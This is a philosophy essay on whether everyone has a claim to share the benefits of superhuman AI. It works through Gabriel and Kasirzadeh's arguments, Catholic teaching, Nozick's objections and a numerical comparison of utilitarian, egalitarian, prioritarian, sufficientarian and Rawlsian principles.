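In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the obstetric forceps. Until then, a doctor facing a difficult birth might perform a caesarean section, which often killed the mother, or try to break her pubic bone. Forceps were far safer, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business, even hiding them under drapes during deliveries. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps had become standard practice.

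In 1959, by contrast, Volvo took out an open patent on the three-point seat belt that its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed, so any carmaker could use the design without paying. The belt halved the rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. It has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, use both stories to introduce their view that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, by which they mean technology that transforms many parts of life and could do enormous good. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose gains they want people to share, though they say the paper represents only their own views. They argue that people must receive something from the technology, and that the opportunity to buy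 it is not enough. In their view, the makers may receive more than other people but may not keep all the benefits.

The seat belt is an imperfect model for superhuman AI. Volvo lost some licence fees by giving its design away but endangered nobody, whereas publishing the design of a superhuman AI could give a weapon to anyone with enough computers to run it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that makers may have to keep dangerous knowledge to themselves, and suggest that makers share the benefits through services and tools instead. The holders could therefore keep their AI's design secret, as the Chamberlens did with their forceps, but would still owe everyone its benefits.

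### Five grounds for a claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, which differ in whom they cover and in how long the claim lasts.

| Ground | Who has a claim | Does it end once basic needs are met? |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People whose basic needs go unmet | Yes, though the standard of a decent life may rise |
| Beneficence | Anyone the makers could help greatly at little cost | No |
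| Circumstances of birth | People who are worse off through bad luck | No, it lasts as long as the unchosen inequality |
| Shared knowledge | Everyone who contributes, and arguably everyone | No |
| Global economic institutions | People who live under unjust global rules | Not unless the rules are also just |

The most familiar basis for this view is human rights. Under Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a shorter list of basic rights, including rights to food, health, education and shelter. They argue that if a technology is necessary for securing these, or is the best practical way to secure them, people who lack them have a claim to it. In an epidemic, for example, their claim to a drug can override its maker's right to exclusive control. They concede that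 AI is not yet necessary in this way for most purposes.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a state fails in its duty, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. This is their reply to the objection that human rights bind states and not engineers, and it is convincing, at least in emergencies. If a lifeguard doesn't help someone who is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach now has a duty to do so.

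But under this argument, people who controlled superhuman AI would owe very little. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Paying each of them another $3 a day would cost roughly $900 billion a year, which is less than 1% of current world output. Schools and clinics would add substantially to the cost, but if the economy grew a thousandfold, the holders would barely notice it. Nobody else would have a claim on the rest of their money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the content of rights can grow with technology. If AI made it cheap to keep people healthy until the age of 120, a person who died at 80 for lack of treatment might have a complaint that nobody has today.

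Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Act consequentialists hold that people must always do whatever has the best results overall, and on that view makers who hoard a technology plainly act wrongly. Many philosophers find act consequentialism too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a weaker principle, that anyone who can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. An obvious objection is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. They answer that what matters is the cost relative to the good it can do, that morality sometimes requires large sacrifices, and that well-designed institutions can pay inventors a return while spreading the benefits.

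Defenders of a duty of beneficence could add that most of the cost comes before there is anything to share. Once a superhuman AI exists, sharing what it produces might require the holders to give up only luxuries they would hardly notice losing. The more serious problem with beneficence is that a duty to do good need not give any particular person a claim. A rich woman who never gives to charity may be acting wrongly, but the hospital down the road has no claim to her money. She could also do a great deal of good while leaving some people out, such as those who are expensive to reach. Beneficence therefore better explains why the holders should be generous than why each person is entitled to something.

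The argument from circumstances of birth starts from the luck of where people are born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. Many people think it is unfair for anyone to be worse off through no fault of their own, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh infer that the fortunate should help to correct this. Sharing AI is a powerful way to help, since access to earlier technologies such as steam and electricity did much to determine which countries grew rich. The argument does not depend on who caused global poverty, so it is hard to refute with economic history.

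It also seems to leave out people who have already been lucky. A Swiss dentist, for example, was lucky in where she was born. But if superhuman AI made a few founders millions of times richer than everyone else, she too would be far worse off than them, largely because of luck. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention that chance plays a part in discovery, as when penicillin turned up in a stray Petri dish, and it surely also affects which of several rival companies finishes first.

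Critics may agree that the world is unfair but deny that anyone who didn't cause the unfairness has a duty to correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the duty partly by pointing out that fairness matters a great deal in ordinary life, and partly by appealing to their other arguments. This is a reasonable strategy, but it means the argument from birth won't persuade anyone who thinks people owe strangers only what they have taken from them.

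### Debts to the people who made AI possible

The two remaining arguments are better suited to such critics because they start from what the makers have received. AI draws on an enormous stock of knowledge, from the logic of Leibniz and Boole to the latest published research. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, scientists have built this stock through a practice in which people who draw on it also contribute to it, and AI companies have joined that practice. The companies also depend on people who are working now, including miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers. Wages, taxes and purchases pay back some of this, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that they repay everyone fairly.

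Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider people who don't seem to contribute, such as fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. They answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so in practice it is best to make sure everyone benefits. This works for a farmer, who may well have fed an engineer, but less well for a newborn, who has clearly contributed nothing yet. For children, they appeal to the need to keep the whole system of knowledge healthy. That is a good reason to invest in children, but it treats them as future contributors rather than as people who are already owed something. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also consider a different premise, that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common. Since building AI requires metals and energy, a newborn would then own a share of some of the inputs.

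The last argument concerns the rules of the world economy. Philosophers often hold that a state must treat its citizens justly because it coerces them, organises their cooperation and shapes their lives whether or not they agree. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the global economy now does all of these things. They also think its rules are unjust. For instance, rich countries can protect their own industries while opening poorer countries' industries to competition, and a group that seizes power can sell the country's oil as though it were the rightful owner. Those who profit from the system share a duty to repair it, and AI companies profit from it a great deal.

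Some theorists would apply the same principles of justice worldwide as within a country, while others would apply weaker ones across borders. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the present economy fails even the weaker standards, since 650 million people suffer from hunger and 150 million children from stunting. This argument is strong as long as those failures last, but it doesn't support a claim for people who already benefit from the current rules.

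Both arguments partly depend on people continuing to cooperate with the makers, which is a bigger weakness for superhuman AI than for seat belts because the makers of AI might stop needing other people. Suppose that in twenty years machines do the mining, teaching and research for a small group of holders who trade with nobody else. Ordinary people would contribute nothing new to the AI, and little economic cooperation would remain for rules of justice to govern. The holders would still owe something for the knowledge and labour that got them there, but more and more of the people they owed would be dead. Arguments from human rights, beneficence and the unfairness of luck do not depend on anyone being useful, so they hold up better in that future.

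Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their conclusion an overlapping consensus, and consider it safer because it rests on five arguments instead of one. This holds for the poorest people, whose claim is supported by all five. The claim of a comfortable office worker in a rich country rests mainly on beneficence and shared knowledge, and that of the baby on a remote island mainly on human rights, luck and perhaps the common ownership of the earth. So everyone probably has a claim, but on different grounds, and a person who accepts only one or two of the arguments may have to leave somebody out.

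### The universal destination of goods

In Catholic teaching, even a newborn baby has a claim to the world's goods. The principle of the universal destination of goods holds that God intended the earth and what it contains for the use of all human beings. Private property is legitimate, and popes have defended it firmly against socialism, but it is a way of putting goods to use for everyone, so an owner is something like a steward. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas concluded from this that a starving man who openly takes bread he needs to survive does not steal, because his need makes the bread his.

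Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on workers and capital that is usually said to have begun modern Catholic social teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite it for the dignity on which human rights rest and for the common ownership of natural resources.

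The Church had already come close to extending the principle from bread to software in 1991, when John Paul II wrote that the possession of know-how, technology and skill was becoming no less important than the ownership of land. If he was right, the owner of a superhuman AI is in much the same position as someone who owns all the farmland in a country. Leo's views on taxes and on sharing the benefits of innovation follow naturally from the principle.

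Two other principles of Catholic teaching guard against a crude reading of this one. One is the common good, the set of social conditions that allow people, and the groups they belong to, to reach their fulfilment more fully. It includes things that nobody can share out among households, such as honest courts and a language in which people can trust one another. A holder who sent everyone a large cheque while the courts and the newspapers decayed would distribute goods widely but still damage the common good.

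Subsidiarity is the principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. A ministry should help a village school that is short of money, but shouldn't run it from the capital if the villagers can manage. If the smaller body can do a job adequately, the job stays there, even if somebody else could do it better. This matters with superhuman AI, because if tasks belonged to whoever performs them best, the AI would soon run every school, clinic and parish council. Leo's call for wider discussion of AI companies' constitutions is in the same spirit.

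A reader who doesn't believe in God can accept much of this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite secular versions of common ownership, including Thomas Paine's view that the uncultivated earth is everyone's property. But Paine's version supports a smaller claim than the Catholic principle, which also covers what people make from the earth. If humanity jointly owns only natural resources such as copper and sunlight, a company owes rent only on those, and they may account for a tiny part of what a superhuman AI is worth.

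### Nozick's defence of the makers

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), denied that anybody else has a general claim on what people make. On his entitlement theory, a holding is just if its owner acquired it justly from nature, or received it justly from someone entitled to it. Justice also requires correcting past violations of these rules, but nothing more. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on how it came about, not on how equal it is or how badly anyone needs the money.

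Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A society starts with whatever distribution of wealth you consider fair, and then a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain play. He ends up $250,000 richer, and the distribution no longer matches the original. But the fans were entitled to their quarters and chose to give them to him, so it is hard to see who could complain. To keep the original distribution, the government would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick thought that taxing what people earn by their labour was on a par with forced labour.

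Applied to AI, Nozick's argument is stronger than its opponents sometimes allow. Suppose a company raises money from willing investors, pays its engineers what they agreed to, buys its chips at the market price, and sells its services to willing customers. Each step looks fair, and if the founders end up owning most of the world's wealth, that is only the result of these steps. A farmer who never dealt with the company has lost nothing to it. On this view, he may hope for the company's generosity, but he has no right to a share.

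Whether Nozick's theory defends a particular fortune depends on how it was obtained. His rule about past injustice could undo many holdings, since some of the world's wealth came from stolen land and rigged trade. Under that rule, an AI company that had copied books without permission would owe something to their writers, but not to humanity as a whole.

### Unasked benefits and AI trained on public knowledge

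Nozick also answers the argument from shared knowledge. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and Rawls after him, had proposed a principle of fairness, under which anyone who benefits from other people's cooperation must do their part in return. Nozick imagines that the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records, telling stories and reading the news. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. After 138 days your turn comes, but you would rather have had no broadcasts than give up a day. Nozick thinks it obvious that you don't have to take your turn.

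The principle could require people to contribute only when they gain more than they give, but Nozick thinks this still isn't enough. You might gain the least from the broadcasts and still have to give as much as neighbours who treasure them. Or you might want the neighbours to read the Talmud on air instead of philosophy, in which case taking your turn would only entrench the programme you want to change. He compares enforcing the principle to giving someone a book and then grabbing money from them to pay for it.

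Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the passive listener at a window in Nozick's example, deliberately gather public knowledge on an industrial scale, train their systems on it and sell the results. They are more like a man who records all 364 days of his neighbours' broadcasts and uses them to open a radio station. Nobody forced the broadcasts on him, so he can't complain that he never asked for them.

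This answers the complaint about unasked benefits, but it doesn't establish a debt. Suppose a retired teacher has spent years writing about beetles for a free online encyclopaedia, and a company trains an AI on her articles. She can still read them just as before. She gave them away, and the company doesn't come to owe her for them just because it grows rich. But she may have written them in the belief that others who used the encyclopaedia would also give something back. If the company uses the whole encyclopaedia and gives nothing back, she has some reason to feel cheated, and fewer people may write about beetles in future. That seems enough to show that the company ought to give something back, but hardly enough to show how much, or that it owes anything to people who have written nothing.

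An obligation to contribute doesn't by itself entitle anyone to force the company to pay. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* notes that Nozick explicitly denied that all obligations owed to others are enforceable. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that fairness might oblige a company to contribute even if it would be wrong to compel it. That makes their position easier to defend but less useful, because if the obligation isn't enforceable, no legislature may use it to justify taxing the company, and everyone's claim depends on the conscience of the holders.

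Nozick's position on this changed little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes a 2001 interview in which he called rumours of his departure from libertarianism "much exaggerated". He still held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference. Anyone who believes that a starving person has an enforceable right to food will reject this view, and most countries' tax systems already conflict with it.

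### The Lockean proviso

Nozick himself accepted one important limit on property. Owning something means that others may no longer use it without permission, and it isn't obvious how one person can impose that duty on everybody else by acting alone. John Locke's answer was that people own their labour and so come to own what they mix it with, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick doubted that mixing what you own with something unowned makes it yours. He asked whether pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the sea's owner or just waste the juice. But he kept a weaker form of Locke's condition, known as the Lockean proviso, in which the crucial point is whether taking an unowned thing makes others worse off. Taking a grain of sand from Coney Island doesn't, because plenty of sand remains.

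Nozick's proviso says that taking ownership of something must not leave other people worse off. Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert would violate it, so he may not charge whatever he likes for the water. The same applies if he owned one of several water holes and the rest dried up through no fault of his. Nor may the owner of an island order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea. In each case, Nozick holds that the owner never had the right to exclude people in such an emergency, so there is no right to override. An owner can also satisfy the proviso by compensating people until they are no worse off than they would have been.

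At first sight, the proviso doesn't help people who want a share of AI. Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Patients may die without it, but they would have died if he had never been born, and they are still free to buy the same chemicals. A company that builds an AI from chips and public text could make the same argument. The proviso also doesn't protect a translator who loses her living to an AI that learned from her translations, because Nozick excludes harm caused by new competition.

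The comparison with the researcher holds only while others could still build their own AI. Nozick says that a patent must not stop people who independently invent the same thing from using it. Since independent invention is hard to prove once an invention is published, he suggests that patents should expire after roughly the time it would have taken someone else to invent it. The Chamberlens kept their forceps secret, so it is unusually clear how long independent invention took. Palfijn needed about a century, so by Nozick's rule of thumb the family might have deserved a very long patent. If Cotra is right about how close the leading AI companies are, the winner's exclusive right would last only a few months.

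A holder who used superhuman AI to shut down rival projects, as Soares's plan for a rescue allows, would go much further than enforcing a patent, because he would be stopping people from making something they could otherwise have made. Nozick allows people to prohibit very risky activities, but he thinks they must compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. The holder could answer that a reckless project would have killed everyone, including its own staff, so its owners have lost nothing. That answer is fair as long as nobody else knows how to build the AI safely. If the ban continues after others have learned how, it deprives them of a technology that might have doubled their lifespans, and the holder owes them compensation on principles a libertarian can accept.

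The proviso might also apply if AI used up things that people need. Machines that do all profitable work could outbid humans for land, energy and eventually food. Nozick believed that a free market would not violate the proviso, partly because prices rise as someone tries to buy up all of something. But rising prices protect only people who have something to sell, and most people have nothing to sell but their labour. If their labour became worthless, they would be like travellers at the last water hole. Nozick's confidence also concerned businesses that merely compete. He contrasted these with protective agencies, private bodies that do some of the work of a police force, which can become dominant because they use force. A company whose AI could overpower an army is more like a protective agency than a drug manufacturer.

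Even then, people would not get much. Nozick measures losses against a baseline that he admits is very low, roughly how people would fare if nobody could turn unowned things into private property. He notes that the socialist Charles Fourier wanted society to guarantee everyone a minimum income as compensation for the lost freedom to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick replies that this would be due only to people whom civilisation had left worse off overall. By that standard, the holders might meet their whole obligation by keeping everyone as well fed as a successful hunter-gatherer. An argument that implies this would be enough in a world of nearly unlimited wealth is probably wrong. Its most likely mistake is to assume that people may complain only when they have lost something, and never because someone who could help them with almost no sacrifice lets them go without.

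### How large a share, and whether it includes a say

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that in a world like the present one, everyone is owed "something significant". How much depends on factors including how badly off people are, how large the benefits are, what each party contributed, and whether governments are doing their part. They don't combine these into a formula. They also leave open how to share the benefits, which could be through free access, ordinary sales, public services or a fund. Money for a fund could come from the Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits.

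This vagueness matters more as the sums grow. The world now produces roughly $14,000 a year for each person alive. If AI multiplied that by a thousand and the people who controlled it kept 99% of the total, the remaining 1% would come to about $140,000 a year for each person. That is surely significant, and most people would be several times richer. Whether that division would be just depends on whether justice is about having enough, helping the worst off first, or equality, and the claim to benefit does not settle which.

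Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately separate the claim to benefits from any right to a say in governing the technology, though they think there probably is such a right. They also list, without developing it, an argument from non-domination, which holds that wide access to technology can stop some people from imposing their will on others. A monthly payment doesn't do that if the payer can cancel it, so a ruler who shared all the benefits without consulting anyone could still accept the five arguments they do develop.

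## Which distributive principle should apply

Suppose the holders of superhuman AI have agreed to share its benefits with everyone. They still have to decide how much each person gets. In a simplified case, humanity consists of the builders (1% of people), a middle group (49%) and the poorest half. The holders can divide what the AI produces in one of three ways.

| Resources per person | Builders (1%) | Middle group (49%) | Poorest half (50%) | Average |
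|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.18 |
| Option A | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 105.4 |
| Option B | 100 | 50 | 5 | 28 |
| Option C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Everyone gains under A and B. The builders lose under C, while the other 99% gain. The more equal options have smaller totals because the builders might have less reason to expand the AI's work if they kept less of the proceeds. Nozick would not rank the options without knowing how the builders acquired their AI, because only the history of a distribution matters on his entitlement theory. Anyone who thinks the pattern of shares matters too needs a principle for comparing patterns.

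### Adding up welfare

If the holders chose the largest total of resources, they would choose A, and 95% of the resources would go to the builders. Utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of welfare, have good reason not to add up resources this way, because a hundred dollars does far more for a hungry family than for a millionaire.

A common way to represent this is to treat welfare as the logarithm of resources. With base-10 logarithms, every tenfold increase adds one point of welfare, whether a person goes from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Average welfare is then 0.53 under A, 1.20 under B and 0.78 under C, so a utilitarian should choose B. Moving from A to B, each builder loses two points, but everyone else gets five times as much and gains 0.70 points each.

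In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) objected that people who regard one another as equals would not accept a principle that can give some of them worse lives just to increase the sum. In the example, a utilitarian using the logarithmic scale would still prefer B to C if B left the poorest half with only 1 unit each instead of 5, because the middle group's gains would outweigh the loss. Utilitarians usually reply that real societies seldom work like this, but Rawls thought it unwise to let people's basic interests depend on such calculations.

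### Equality and levelling down

Egalitarians care about how people's shares compare. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) distinguishes two kinds. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think inequality is unjust only if somebody has acted wrongly in producing or maintaining it. Parfit imagines a world in which nobody has crossed the Atlantic and the people on one side are much better off than those on the other. A telic egalitarian regrets this, but a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice, because neither group knows that the other exists. The holders of a superhuman AI would know that other people had less, so both kinds of egalitarian could object to option A.

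C is the best option if only equality matters. But someone who cared only about equality would be just as satisfied if everyone had 0.2. Most egalitarians therefore value welfare as well, and have to weigh the two. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 150 with one where half are at 199 and half at 200. Most egalitarians would accept this tiny inequality for the large gain in welfare. But they would prefer everyone at 150 to a world with half at 101 and half at 200, even though the unequal world has a slightly higher average. They have no formula for the cases in between and must use their judgement. An egalitarian who also values welfare could therefore choose either B or C.

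Parfit's main objection to telic egalitarianism is the problem he calls levelling down. Suppose the holders choose B, and then a disaster destroys everything anyone has above 5 units. Nobody is better off, and half of humanity has lost a great deal, yet a telic egalitarian must say the world has improved in one way. Some egalitarians answer that the disaster would still be bad overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this is not enough, since we should also reject a theory that is wrong about which facts can make an outcome better.

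An egalitarian could answer that some things are bad without being bad for anybody. Many people think it is bad if a murderer goes on to live happily, even if his happiness hurts no one, and unfairness might be bad in the same way. In *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) defends egalitarianism and argues that giving priority to the worse off is no substitute for it.

Deontic egalitarians escape the objection because they can hold that the worse off have a claim to be raised up but not to have others brought down. But they have no complaint about inequality that arises naturally, so they would have no reason to redistribute manna if the wind blew more of it into some people's laps than others'. Parfit thinks it far-fetched that the manna would belong to whoever it fell on. Superhuman AI differs from manna because people worked to build it, though luck also plays a part.

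### Priority for the worse off

Parfit sets out an alternative, the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He borrows a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel about a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The family can move to a city where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. A utilitarian should choose the suburb, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child.

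A prioritarian does not care how people compare, although this sounds like a concern for equality. Parfit's analogy is that people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a starving person's claim would be just as urgent if everyone else were starving too. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in the disaster that levels everyone down.

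Under the Priority View, resources should go to the poor instead of the rich because they improve a poor person's life more, and because each improvement matters more morally when the person is worse off. We can represent this moral weighting by taking the square root of each person's welfare before averaging. The results are 0.51 for A, 1.07 for B and 0.88 for C, so B is still the best option.

Parfit gives no formula, so the square root is only an illustration, but only a much steeper discount would favour C. Under B, each person in the poorest half has 0.08 fewer points of welfare than under C, while each person in the middle group has 0.92 more and each builder has 1.22 more. Allowing for the size of the groups, a prioritarian should choose C only if a point of welfare matters nearly twelve times as much when it goes to the poorest half as when it goes to anyone else.

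Parfit also distinguishes giving priority to the worst-off people from giving priority to the most urgent needs. Suppose the holders can use their AI either to treat a painful disease that affects rich people or to provide cheap seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment would bring only slight relief, and everyone concerned would rather have a holiday. On the Priority View, the holidays come first. Parfit does not find it absurd to treat the disease first, but points out that this would help people who are better off, and help them less.

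### Having enough

In *On Inequality*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2015) argues that what matters morally is whether each person has enough money. If everyone did, it would be of "no special or deliberate concern" that some people had more. Suppose 4 units are enough. Option A then fails because half of humanity falls short. B and C both pass, and Frankfurt's principle gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

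This result depends almost entirely on the threshold. If 1 unit is enough, all three options pass. If people need 5.5, only C passes. If they need 8, nobody has enough under C, but half of humanity does under A and B. Someone who wanted as many people as possible to have enough would then rank the equal division last.

According to *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016), Frankfurt takes having enough to mean being reasonably content, so the amount that counts as enough depends on a person's aims and circumstances. The paper argues that his original arguments have serious problems he has not properly dealt with. A standard based on contentment, like the desire account of a good life, would tempt the holders to change what people want.

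*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* criticises Frankfurt for dismissing concern about inequality after economists, epidemiologists and others had spent two decades studying its effects. If wide gaps damage people's health or their trust in one another, as some researchers believe, how much the rich have can affect whether the poor have enough. Frankfurt could accept this and still deny that inequality matters in itself.

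### The original position

Rawls's own answer begins with the original position, in which people behind the veil of ignorance choose the principles of justice for their society. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, their talents or what they want from life. Since they cannot design principles to suit themselves, Rawls takes whatever they would agree on to be fair.

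Rawls argues that people in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone equal basic rights and liberties, which people may not trade for money. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the inequalities benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this last condition, known as the difference principle, as a requirement to make the least advantaged better off than they would be under any other economic system.

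In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) sketches how people would reach this principle. Nobody behind the veil can reasonably expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so they begin with equality. Rawls assumes that they are not envious, so they would allow inequalities that made everyone better off. Those who gained least would in effect have a veto. The builders may have more than other people only if this gives the poorest half more than the 6 units they have under C. A and B do not meet that condition, so C is the best of the three. If a fourth option gave the groups 100, 50 and 7, Rawls would prefer it to C, but a strict egalitarian would not.

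The veil alone does not lead to this result. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device to defend utilitarianism. Suppose there are *n* people, with welfare *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>, and you think you are equally likely to be any of them. Your expected welfare is (*u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *u*<sub>n</sub>)/*n*, which is the average. You should therefore choose B, where you would have a 49% chance of 50 units and a 50% chance of 5.

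Rawls replies that people behind the veil have no grounds to assume equal chances. He thinks they should follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. He admits that this rule is not sensible in general, but thinks it makes sense when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about anything above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and could end up with something intolerable if they gamble.

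Under these conditions, Rawls's argument gives people a good reason to avoid A if having only 1 unit would be intolerable, but much less reason to choose C over B. Someone in the poorest half under B has 5 units instead of 6, which is not a disaster, and most people would care a good deal about the chance of having 50.

Rawls also discusses the objection that the difference principle could allow or forbid a billion-dollar gain for the rich depending on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answers that such choices do not arise in practice, because in a competitive economy with good schools, more and more people acquire the skills that earn high incomes, which tends to reduce inequality. That is a reasonable assumption when people are paid for their skills. But if AI did nearly all the work, better schools would do little to reduce the builders' lead, and the choices Rawls dismissed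 could become common.

### Resources, welfare or capabilities

The results so far are as follows.

| Principle | Measure used | A | B | C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total resources | Average resources | 105.4 | 28 | 6 | A |
| Greatest total welfare | Average logarithm of resources | 0.53 | 1.20 | 0.78 | B |
| Priority | Average square root of welfare | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.88 | B |
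| Equality | Gap between builders and poorest | 9,999 | 95 | 0 | C |
| Difference principle | Resources of the poorest | 1 | 5 | 6 | C |
| Sufficiency | Share of people with at least 4 units | 50% | 100% | 100% | B or C |
| Entitlement | How people came by their shares | unknown | unknown | unknown | none |

Option B comes first or second on every measure that gives a ranking, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone unsure which principle is right. The holders would also find B easier to accept than C, which would leave the builders with less than they had before the AI existed.

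Philosophers disagree about what to measure. Rawls compares people by their primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Frankfurt writes about money. Utilitarians count welfare, and so does Parfit, although he allows it to include health, education and length of life as well as happiness. In his examples, each unit benefits every recipient equally. He could not have used units of resources, because the same amount of money usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one.

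Sen objected to Rawls's measure because people need different amounts of the same goods to be able to do the same things. Suppose everyone gets 6 units under option C, but one woman has to spend 3 of hers on carers and equipment. Her share of resources is equal, but the 3 units she has left for everything else fall below a threshold of 4. Measuring shares by welfare would take account of her extra costs, but it would also give more to someone who is miserable without a private island. The capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum would help her without helping the person who wants the island, as long as owning one doesn't count as a central capability.

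The choice of measure affects what the holders should give people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that sharing technology has some advantages over sending money, particularly foreign aid, which often comes with conditions and distorts the local economy. Mobile phones have helped people in poor countries earn a living, learn and deal with emergencies, which in Sen's terms has added to their capabilities. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also report that two billion people have no internet access. If the holders offered everyone a free account with their AI, about a quarter of humanity could not use it, so the same offer would leave people with very unequal capabilities.

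### What abundance changes

Bostrom and colleagues argue that three aims, including universal benefit, deserve extra weight when people divide the gains from superintelligence. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk that a superintelligence destroys humanity, so fairness requires that she also share the gains if all goes well. This is a further reason to give everybody something. It may even support equal shares, since everyone risks one life, although a child risks more years than her grandfather, and people who live well may have more to lose than people who live badly.

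They also recommend what they call epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. Many wishes are cheap to satisfy and arouse little opposition except over their cost. Somebody should fulfill them when doing so takes only a tiny fraction of the world's resources. For example, if world output grew 50 to 75 times from its 2017 level, 5% of it would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that rate, the roughly six doublings needed would take about two hundred years, but AI could make growth much faster.

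In such a world, the priority is to keep generosity from falling to zero. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everyone on Earth an excellent life. Whether the state gave 0.1% or 10% might then matter little, but whether it gave 0.1% or nothing might matter a great deal. They see two ways to secure this minimum. Either many people with different values each keep some influence over the future, or whoever holds most of the power is at least slightly generous. The second way relies heavily on one person's character, but it requires much less than complete selflessness.

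Their third aim is continuity, which means that the arrival of AI should not concentrate wealth and power, or reshuffle them between people, more than it has to. Reshuffling is an odd remedy for inequality, because people who want to help the poor usually want to narrow the gap, not to have a few poor people trade places with the rich. But continuity favors those who are well off now, since the average person in the poorest half could expect to gain if everyone's position were reassigned by lot.

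Nobody yet knows who will build the first superintelligence. Most people would prefer a guaranteed share of its benefits to a small chance of getting all of them, so it makes sense to agree now on a kind of insurance, in which the winners compensate everyone else. This uncertainty is a partly real version of Rawls's imaginary veil of ignorance. But it is shrinking, and someone who works at a leading AI company is already less uncertain about their position than a farmer in Niger.

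Wealth alone would not settle which principle is right. Suppose every figure under A, B and C were a thousand times higher. On the logarithmic scale, each person's welfare would rise by 3 points, so B would keep the same lead. Egalitarians and Rawls would still choose C. Only the person who cares about sufficiency would judge differently, because the poorest half would have 1,000 units each under A, far above the threshold of 4. Option A would also satisfy epsilon-magnanimity.

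A logarithmic scale implies that more resources always help at least a little, which might not be true. Everyone reaches at least 1,000 units under all three options, so if resources above that level improved no one's life, people who count only welfare would have no reason to prefer one option over another. Whether abundance makes the choice of principle unimportant therefore depends on whether anything people care about remains scarce.

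### Goods that stay scarce

Some goods are scarce because there is only one of them. An AI could build a perfect copy of a house on a Cornish bay, but the family who used to spend summers there may want the original. Under option A, each builder can bid a thousand times as much for it as anyone in the middle group, and that remains true if everyone becomes a thousand times richer. Someone could have enough by Frankfurt's standard and still be outbid every time, so relative wealth matters even to people who feel no envy. There are alternatives to selling to the highest bidder. Parfit mentions that a fair lottery may be the just way to allocate something indivisible, and the owners of a bay could open it to everybody.

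Status is scarce for a different reason. Not everyone can be among the most admired people in the world, and paying the others more does not change that. Separate communities can spread status out a little, since someone with low status at work may be the most admired member of a chess club. But if the builders had saved the world and also owned most of it, they would probably rank highest by every measure that most people care about.

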